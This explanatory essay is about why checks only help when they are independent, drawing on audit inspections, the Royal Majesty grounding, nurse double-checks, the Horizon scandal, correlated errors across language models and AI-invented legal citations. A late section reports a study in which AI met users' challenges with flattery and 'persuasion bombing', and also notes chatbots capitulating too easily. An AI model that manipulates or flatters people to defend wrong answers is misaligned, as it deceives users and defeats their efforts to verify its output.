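Regulators inspect a selection of audits each year and publish the results. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits in 2025 in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. It was 5% at Deloitte and at EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. At the next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, it was 33% and 34%.

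The figures for the four largest firms pass the tests an analyst would apply. Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each firm, so each rate must be a multiple of 1/64. No such multiple rounds to 4% or 7%, but three, six and eight deficient audits round to the reported 5%, 9% and 13%. Across the four firms, 20 of 256 audits were deficient, which matches the published total of 8%.

However, the same total was 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, and George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved so fast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He also had the AI model Claude calculate the chance that luck explains the fall from 20% to 8%, and he checked the result, which was about one in 14,000. Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more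 lenient. The Trump administration had replaced all but one of the regulator's board members and cut its budget, and the regulator didn't explain the improvement, though it had published an explanation the year before. He admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the inspection process secret. A change in which audits the inspectors chose could also explain part of the fall. Kramer compared the result with what he expected, as an auditor does with a balance, but he couldn't see the documents behind it.

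Results outside the largest firms are much worse. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, 39% of audits were deficient in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) gives a rate of about half for eight mid-sized firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

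Accounts can be correct even when the audit of them was deficient. PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its report on Deloitte, where three of the 64 audits were deficient. An auditor may have tested too few invoices in a correct ledger, for example. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led the company to correct its published accounts. That figure probably makes audits look better than they are, because companies correct only the errors that someone finds, and an auditor who tests too little may miss some.

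British inspectors grade audits differently, so their results are not comparable with the American ones. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 audits. Of these, 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. The share with good results was at least 89% at each of the four largest firms, 50% at BDO, and 46% at firms outside the largest six, though inspectors looked at only 13 audits there.

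Inspectors usually choose risky audits, which could make auditors look worse than they are. At the six largest firms, the FRC also inspected some lower-risk audits and found no significant difference in quality. The most common weakness was in judging whether assets such as factories or acquired businesses had lost value. Inspectors found faults in 49% of the audits where they looked at this, and in 24% of those where they looked at revenue. The value of a factory depends on forecasts of future profits, so the auditor can't check it against a document such as a delivery note and has to challenge the managers' assumptions.

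The FRC's review also summarises what firms think went wrong, including relying too much on last year's audit, paying too little attention to areas that seemed routine, and confirmation bias (the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes). Firms gave these explanations after inspectors had found the faults, so the explanations can't show how often each cause leads to an error. But they fit Kinney and Uecker's finding that a figure auditors have already seen influences what they will accept. Similarly, auditors who copy last year's plan may look for the errors it was designed to find and miss new ones.

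Firms have responded with training on bias, coaching and earlier reviews by senior staff, and some have hired psychologists. They also say junior staff need to feel safe to challenge what they see. Writing down an expected figure can help, because a junior who wrote £1.97 million before opening the ledger has a specific reason to question £2.6 million, even if the rest of the team finds it normal.

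## Checking a source against an independent one

Auditors compare a ledger with delivery notes and bank statements because a mistake in the ledger probably won't be in those records too. People who check a chatbot's answer against a website or another chatbot get the same advantage only if the other source wouldn't be wrong for the same reason.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a chatbot and an encyclopedia each answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the encyclopedia will be wrong on about a tenth of the questions the chatbot gets wrong, so both will be wrong on about ten. If they give the same wrong answer to a third of those, they will agree on a wrong answer about 3.3 times. They will agree on the right answer about 810 times, so an agreed answer will be wrong about 0.4% of the time (3.3/813.3).

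Now suppose the chatbot learned many of its facts from the encyclopedia, and 50 of its 100 errors are in the encyclopedia too. The encyclopedia's other 50 errors are on questions the chatbot got right. The two then agree on 850 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so when they agree, the answer is wrong 5.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the chatbot alone. The encyclopedia is as accurate as before, but its agreement now removes less than half of the doubt about the chatbot's answer instead of nearly all of it.

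| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they agree | 813 | 900 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 3 (0.4%) | 50 (5.6%) |
| Questions on which they disagree | 187 | 100 |
| Disagreements in which the chatbot is wrong | 97 (52%) | 50 (50%) |

The calculation is shorter using odds. Let *t* be the chance that the encyclopedia agrees with the chatbot when the chatbot is right, and *s* the chance that it gives the same wrong answer when the chatbot is wrong. Agreement multiplies the odds that the chatbot is right by *t*/*s*. With independent errors, *t* is 0.90 and *s* is 0.033, so the odds rise from 9:1 to 243:1. With shared errors, *t* is 0.94 and *s* is 0.50, so the odds rise only to 17:1. Since *t* can't exceed 1, how much agreement raises the odds depends mostly on *s*.

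When the chatbot and the encyclopedia differ, the chatbot is wrong about half the time, whether their errors are independent or half are shared, so these are good answers to check further. But shared errors appear in answers that match, so a user who checks only the disagreements will miss them. That user will find 97 of the chatbot's 100 errors if the errors are independent, but only 50 if half are shared.

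In practice, nobody knows *s*. A user can only ask where the other source got its information and whether the same mistake could have affected both. The crew of a cruise ship failed to ask this in 1995.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

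The ship had left Bermuda for Boston the day before, steering by a GPS receiver, which calculates its position from satellite signals. About an hour into the voyage, the connection to the receiver's antenna failed. The ship's owner had configured the receiver to switch to dead reckoning when this happened. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed, so it didn't allow for the wind and sea pushing the ship west.

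The receiver gave little warning of this failure. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters while on watch. They kept reading positions from the same screen for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours in Lee and See's account of the accident.

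#### Checks that repeated the error

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data. It made its own estimate of the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This was a good test while the GPS receiver was using satellites. After the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they were wrong by the same amount and the alarm stayed silent.

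The captain also required the officers to mark the ship's position on a chart every hour, which they did using positions from the GPS receiver. The marks therefore matched the electronic map, and when the captain looked at both on his visits to the bridge, the ship appeared to be on course. For each of these checks, *s* was close to 1, because the check would have agreed with the GPS position whether that position was right or wrong.

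#### Checks that would have worked

The officers also had several ways to find the ship's position, or at least to discover the error, without using the GPS.

| Available check | What it would have shown | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, which uses radio signals from stations on land | The ship's true position | The second officer, on watch at the grounding, saw it only as a backup in case the GPS failed |
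| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still on the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
| Radar with a range of 12 miles | Nantucket Island | The second officer had set the range to 6 miles |
| Lookouts | Unexpected red lights, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports but did nothing |

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found the two positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the GPS error, which had been growing for more than a day and reached 17 miles that night. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

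At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He couldn't see it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he concluded that it was the right buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Because he had relied on the GPS to identify the buoy, the radar sighting was not an independent check of the GPS position.

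The second officer then failed to see the next buoy on the route, but when the captain telephoned to ask about it, the officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain thought the officer was reporting something he had seen, but the report was one more repetition of the GPS position.

#### Why the officers did not compare

The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers thought it was better than the ship's other instruments, which may have made them complacent. They had also come to treat a silent alarm as evidence of a good position, because in earlier episodes of poor satellite reception, the map had jumped around and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. They didn't know that the alarm could not detect this kind of failure.

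The equipment made comparison harder than necessary. The autopilot received positions from the GPS and Loran-C, but it could use only one at a time and could not compare them or show them together. The officers had learned the system on the job, without any formal course. The NTSB blamed the officers for relying too much on automation and the ship's owner for poor training, and it also found faults in the system's design.

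### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

On the *Royal Majesty*, the same instrument supplied the position and the check. A second person's check can lose its independence in a similar way. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain high-risk medicines before they are given. If the first nurse holds up a syringe and says "five milligrams of morphine", the second will read the label expecting to see that. The check would be more independent if the second nurse worked out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer.

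*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, found that nurses often don't follow double-checking rules. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse get in the way, and some nurses see little need for the check. Some checks are also "primed" rather than independent, meaning that one nurse confirms what the other has said, so two signatures on a form don't show that two people looked for errors.

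The measured benefits of a second check are small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The second nurse seems to have prevented about 29% of the errors. If the second nurse had caught 80% of them, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6. Some errors may have happened after the check, too late for the second nurse to catch them.

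The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. It is about one error avoided for every 1,160 medicines. If each check takes two minutes of a second nurse's time, avoiding one error takes about 39 hours. That may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose but not for one that does little harm.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a later systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. But most of the review's studies did not define or measure how independent the checks were, so they show little about what independent checks could achieve if nurses made them consistently.

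In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff had to give an opioid safely in a room with planted errors. Half of them completed no more than one of the seven items on the double-check list. The dose was checked most often, by 48% of staff, and each of the other items was checked by fewer than 30%. A hospital that compared double checks this incomplete with single checks could easily find no difference.

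A second check can also make the first one worse. According to the study of oncology nurses, double-checking spreads responsibility, and each nurse may be less careful because the other is there. In the earlier calculation, the chatbot's error rate stayed at 10% whether or not anyone consulted the encyclopedia. But if two nurses would each miss 10% of errors when checking alone and 30% when checking with a colleague, 9% of errors would get past both, even if their misses were independent. That is almost as many as one nurse would miss alone.

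Comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only the high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units where a second nurse checked every drug. This is weak evidence that checking every drug is safer, because units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, and checking some drugs is unlikely to be more dangerous than checking none. Units that check only high-risk drugs may instead treat sicker babies or be better at recording mistakes.

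### Leaving the page

A website's design, logo and list of experts all come from the same publisher as its claims, so none of them is an independent check. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading. After a quick look at the site, they open new browser tabs to find out what others say about the organisation behind it. Most people read "vertically", staying on the page and looking for signs of quality there.

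Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites and search for information on social and political issues. The historians and students often trusted features that a publisher can easily manipulate, such as an official-looking design. The historians were experts in evaluating documents, but reading a page carefully can't reveal what its publisher has left out.

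The fact-checkers also searched differently. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* describes their "click restraint", which means looking through the search results before choosing what to open. In one task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit in California, and the fact-checkers quickly found credible information. Digital Promise, an education organisation, reports that the fact-checkers spent longer on the search results than the other groups and judged sources most accurately. Some historians and students left the page but learned little. Stanford News (2017) gives the example of people who searched for an exact phrase without quotation marks.

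The study included only ten fact-checkers, too few to show how large their advantage is, and the tasks were close to their daily work. McGrew's *Internet or Archive* describes a later comparison in which both historians and fact-checkers efficiently found reliable information on a disputed historical claim. Knowing a subject helps people recognise which sources are worth opening.

Students can learn lateral reading. Several American colleges have tried teaching it. In a trial in a civics course, students who had the lessons were more likely afterwards to leave the page and to judge its reliability correctly than students in ordinary classes. Such trials test people soon after the lessons, on tasks that prompt them to check, so they don't show whether people keep checking when nobody has asked them to.

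#### When searching makes things worse

Searching online without this kind of skill can make people more likely to believe false stories. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. In an experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. If 30 in 100 people would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would after being encouraged to search. Repeated experiments gave consistent results.

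The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality information. A reader who finds three pages repeating a false story may think that three publishers independently confirmed it, when all three copied it from one place. The stories in the experiment were also recent, so reliable publishers may not have had time to examine them.

Aslett and colleagues found that searching also consistently raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, which readers might otherwise have doubted too much. Its effect on belief in true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. Searching therefore seems to have made people more willing to believe stories from low-quality sources in general, rather than better at telling true stories from false ones.

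The finding challenges advice that stops at "search for it", although Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, presented it as a challenge to the advice to read laterally. A fact-checker who leaves a page asks who published it and chooses carefully among the search results. Someone who types in a headline and opens the first match may get another copy of the same story. But most people who check a chatbot's answer are not trained fact-checkers, so the experiment may be a better guide to how well they will do.

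### Horizon and the accused postmasters

Readers can usually find another website, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had Loran-C on the same bridge. The postmasters whom the Post Office accused on the evidence of its Horizon software had nothing comparable. They could count the cash in their branch independently of Horizon, but when the count fell short of Horizon's figure, they couldn't tell from the shortfall whether money was missing or the software had made a mistake.

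To check Horizon's figures, a postmaster needed another record of the branch's transactions, or evidence of faults in the software. Postmasters could get these only from the Post Office, which was accusing them, because Horizon held the transaction records, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had the information about faults.

The Post Office could have used the number of convictions as a rough check on its new accounting software. More than 900 postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An auditor who saw convictions per year rise about sevenfold after a change of software would want to test the software before believing its figures. The rise alone would not prove that the software was faulty, because a new system might expose thefts that the old methods had missed. Parliament passed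 an Act in May 2024 to quash the convictions.

#### What courts assume about computers

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer's output to prove a fact in an English court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the repeal, and that prosecutions could fail under the old rule merely because the evidence did not meet its technical requirements.

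Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the principle as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. A defendant only has to show that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But showing even that much requires information about the software, which a postmaster did not have.

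The presumption saves a lot of work because computers supply evidence in huge numbers of cases, including routine driving offences. The Ministry also argued that the presumption was not the main problem in the Horizon cases. It blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing, and doubted that changing the presumption would give more protection. Requiring prosecutors to show that the software was reliable could still help, because they would need to produce records that a defendant could examine, though it couldn't force a dishonest prosecutor to reveal a fault.

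The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the proposal after a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She proposed a revised version in March. By then the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Peers complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament, and asked how people could challenge computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

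The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Such rules might make courts apply the present law more strictly, but they would not bring back the test that Parliament repealed. Nor would they cover civil cases, where the Post Office could demand money from postmasters without prosecuting them. One peer asked the government to extend the change to civil courts.

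### Asking another AI model

Asking a second chatbot takes seconds, far less time than searching for an original document. Its agreement with the first is weaker evidence if different models often make the same mistakes. There is good reason to expect this, since developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One had 71 models and four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other collection, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared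 with an expected 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, so an answer two of them agree on may still be more likely to be right, but their remaining mistakes are harder to catch by comparing models. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, and the trend gives no reason to expect today's models to be more independent.

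Different brand names don't guarantee independence either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were connected. Asking both would have given almost the same result as asking one of them twice.

#### Why voting can fail

The 60% figure would matter little if the models were wrong on different questions. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance that wrong answers coincide from 33% to 60% raises the error rate of agreed answers only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Agreement loses most of its value when the models also tend to fail on the same questions.

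This happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but made independent errors, more than half of them would be right on about 98% of the questions.

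The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because a user without the answers doesn't know which model is best. The vote may have been more accurate than a model chosen at random, but it was far less reliable than 15 independent opinions would have been.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper called *Nine judges, two effective votes*, on panels of AI models that evaluate other models' work. A standard formula shows how nine votes can be worth two. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges are worth about

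*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this is 2. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3.

#### When a second model helps

In the Colombian results, disagreement between models was also a useful warning, although counting votes did not reveal which answer was right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong together on at most 1.6%. On most of the questions where the vote chose the wrong answer, at least one model disagreed with it.

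In the example where the chatbot and the encyclopedia share half of their errors, checking the 100 disagreements finds 50 of the chatbot's errors, while 100 random checks would find about ten. A second model with the same error rates would be just as useful for choosing what to look up, as long as the user treats agreement as weak evidence and still checks important answers when the models agree. With 15 models, at least one would disagree so often that the user would also have to check many right answers.

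A second model helps most when the likely error is a slip, such as misreading a figure or missing a line in a document, because another model may not make the same one. It helps least when the error is a common misconception or comes from confusing information on the web. Yazan and colleagues used questions prone to these errors, which may be why people who consulted other AI tools were clearly more accurate only when the first chatbot was right.

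A user who pastes one chatbot's answer into another and asks whether it is correct is doing something like a primed double check, and the second chatbot may also go along with what the user seems to believe. Asking the original question again in a new conversation and comparing the answers is better. Asking one model to grade another has a related weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one.

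A second model is a much better check when it uses different evidence. Suppose one chatbot answers a tax question from memory, while another opens the tax authority's current guidance and quotes the relevant line. The first model's training could not have distorted that guidance, and the user can open it to check the quote. If both chatbots rely on the same outdated web page, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct.

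## Which professional checks carry over to AI output

Auditors, fact-checkers and navigators developed their checks for ledgers, websites and instruments. Each check assumes something about its source, and AI output fits some of these assumptions better than others.

### Ranking by stakes

Auditors look hardest at the entries where an error could change a reader's decision. This requires knowing what depends on each entry, but not who or what produced it, so the practice carries over to AI output almost unchanged. The main difference is that a ledger has an amount beside every entry, while an AI-written report is mostly prose, so the reader has to work out which sentences the conclusion depends on.

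Some claims matter mainly because other claims depend on them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Someone checking 60 of the 722 at random would have had an 8% chance of picking the manuscript that the other two depended on.

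It is better to start with the results that other results depend on. For example, one manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that this proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mathematician who wants to use it should check those two as well.

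### Recalculating and running the work

Recalculation works when an output follows from its inputs by fixed rules. A reader can use a spreadsheet to check the totals, percentages and growth rates in an AI report as reliably as the figures on an invoice. Most of the text cannot be checked this way, because no calculation can settle whether a market is "maturing".

Code is easier to test than prose because programmers can run it. But if an AI misinterprets the task, the tests it writes can contain the same error. If a programmer asks for a function that counts working days and the AI doesn't account for public holidays, its tests will probably leave them out too, and the code will pass.

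Programmers also review code by reading it, which is practical as long as they can keep up with the author. AI can write far more than anyone can read, and some developers in the survey described earlier admitted approving code they did not fully understand. Programmers can get around this by writing a few tests themselves, from the original request, before they look at the code. Like an auditor's estimate of a balance, these tests can't be influenced by an answer the checker hasn't seen.

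#### The 722 manuscripts

Checking can take the least effort in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. If Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to follow it themselves. They only need to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one in the paper.

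This can save a lot of work. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, but Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is only nine lines long. The statement takes its definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mistake.

Other statements are harder to check. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

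A Lean statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more likely to mislead than a false one, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

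Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a blogger who tried to check it ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend them a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug of the kind that can make it accept a false proof.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because there was only one underlying error and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code. The better reason to rely on the checked proofs is that Lean rejects invalid proofs, however unreliable the AI that wrote them.

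Researchers outside the AI companies can use this method too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. But most subjects have nothing like Lean, and nobody can write a claim such as "demand will grow" in a form that a computer could prove.

### Tracing claims to their sources

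When an auditor traces a ledger entry to a delivery note, the clerk normally made the entry from that note. A chatbot may instead produce a claim and a plausible reference together, without taking either from a document. Tracing assumes that the claim came from the source, and AI output often doesn't meet that assumption. This makes tracing more useful, because a reader who finds that the source doesn't exist has found an error.

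#### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can look up a case in a legal database in about a minute, yet many have given courts cases that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material, mostly fake citations. It held about 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of the American decisions, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

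These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases escaped notice. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody had confirmed that AI was the cause. Some of the growth may have come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's tracker of British cases reached 100, confirmed and suspected, in October 2026. A few days later, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search.

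Tracing a citation means reading the case as well as looking up its name. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a brief that cited four nonexistent cases and misrepresented the legal significance of seven others. A search for the names would have exposed the four fake cases, but someone had to read the other seven to find the misrepresentations. When the court asked for copies of the missing cases, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them.

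A genuine source can also be out of date. In one test, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to the AI Incident Database. GPT-4o is now old, but a reader who only confirms that a paper exists would miss a retraction whichever model cited it.

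Output from specialist tools still needs to be traced to its sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research systems that draw on real documents produced false information 17% to 33% of the time, though the tools have probably changed since those tests. Corrections need tracing too. In a case described in NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a lawyer's "corrected" filing still contained some of the original false citations.

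#### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a A$440,000 report on its welfare system, which the consulting firm Deloitte had used AI to help write. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes three references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

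Deloitte's revised report listed 127 sources instead of 141, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. If the 14 missing sources were all invented, someone who looked up 20 of the original 141 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. At two minutes per source, this check would have taken 40 minutes.

Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content" of the report, as quoted by Fortune (2025). The government department also kept the recommendations, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust them. Removing a false reference doesn't settle whether they can be trusted, because a claim that relied only on that reference now has no support. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court held that lawyers who deleted invented cases but kept the legal claims attached to them had not corrected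 anything.

#### Finding what the AI left out

Tracing an AI's claims to their sources can't reveal what it left out. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study of medical students in which AI-generated clinical notes often omitted important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms. To find omissions, the reader has to look for each important point from the source in the AI's text. An auditor with an AI summary of 500 leases, for example, should also pick some leases and look for them in the summary.

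### Sampling at random

Random sampling requires a defined set of items to draw from, and its conclusions apply only while the source stays the same. Last year's ledger meets both conditions, but a chatbot seems to meet neither, because nobody can list the answers it might give and its developer may replace the model at any time.

Random sampling can measure the error rate of AI answers that already exist, just as an auditor can sample last year's invoices without making a claim about next year's. Suppose a company has used AI to sort 5,000 customer complaints by cause. If it checks 60 of the labels at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of all the labels are wrong. Switching to a new model later doesn't affect that result, though it is a good reason not to use the sample to predict future answers. The company can take another sample from the next batch,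 and a separate one for each kind of task.

The sample needed hardly grows with the size of the batch, so sampling saves far more work on 5,000 labels than on one document. To be 95% confident that no more than three of a report's 60 figures are wrong, a reader would have to check 31 of them and find no errors.

#### When errors cluster

AI errors often cluster by topic. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 complaints concern a new product, and the AI mislabels 62% of these but only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 5%. A random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of this rate, but 60 checks will include only about three complaints about the new product. The product's manager could look at the overall rate and badly overestimate how accurate the labels for that product are.

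The company can solve this by sampling each topic separately. Checking five complaints about the new product would find at least one error more than 99% of the time. But the company first has to suspect that this topic is different. New products, local rules and recent events are sensible topics to sample separately, because a model has probably seen less text about them.

Clustering also makes it risky to check a few documents from start to finish. A person who checks ten figures in each of six AI reports has done 60 checks, but a report that relies on one bad source may be wrong throughout. If errors within a report have a correlation of 0.3, the 60 checks count as only about 16 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced nine AI judges to two. If all 60 figures are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is then about 17%, instead of the 5% that 60 independent checks would give.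 Checking one figure in each of 60 reports would avoid the problem.

#### When the model changes

A company that wants to rely on future answers can keep checking random samples. Suppose a model has been wrong 1% of the time, and its developer replaces it with one that is wrong 5% of the time. If the company checks 60 outputs each month and investigates whenever it finds two or more errors, it has about an 81% chance of noticing the change in the first month. It will also have a false alarm in about 12% of the months when nothing has changed.

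At ten minutes a check, this takes ten hours a month. A company that processes thousands of documents can spare that time, but most individual users can't. A faster method is to keep a set of questions with known answers and ask them again after every update. This can reveal a sudden decline in accuracy, but only on the topics the questions cover.

### Asking an independent source

Comparing an AI's answer with original documents is usually an independent check. Other AI models often share its errors, and asking the AI to defend its own answer is not an independent check.

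In a Harvard study described by Axios, the more consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged AI answers they believed were wrong, the more the AI used persuasive tactics such as flattery. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". A checker who treated each new argument as further evidence would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

Chatbots can also give in too easily. Axios notes the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it was wrong and then makes another mistake. If a chatbot defends wrong answers and abandons right ones, its reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of whether the original answer was correct. Challenging it is still worthwhile if the reply includes something the user can check elsewhere, such as a page number or a calculation.

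### Signing for the work

When professionals sign a document, they accept responsibility for it. A signature protects readers if the signer can check the work, has time to do so and faces consequences if it is wrong. An AI can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so a person or company has to sign for its output.

Courts apply this rule strictly. In an order quoted by Law & Crime, appeal judges wrote that a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its citations are accurate, whether a colleague or a computer wrote the first draft. Their usual penalties are $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. The penalties in that case would have totaled at least $16,500, but the judges capped them at $10,000.

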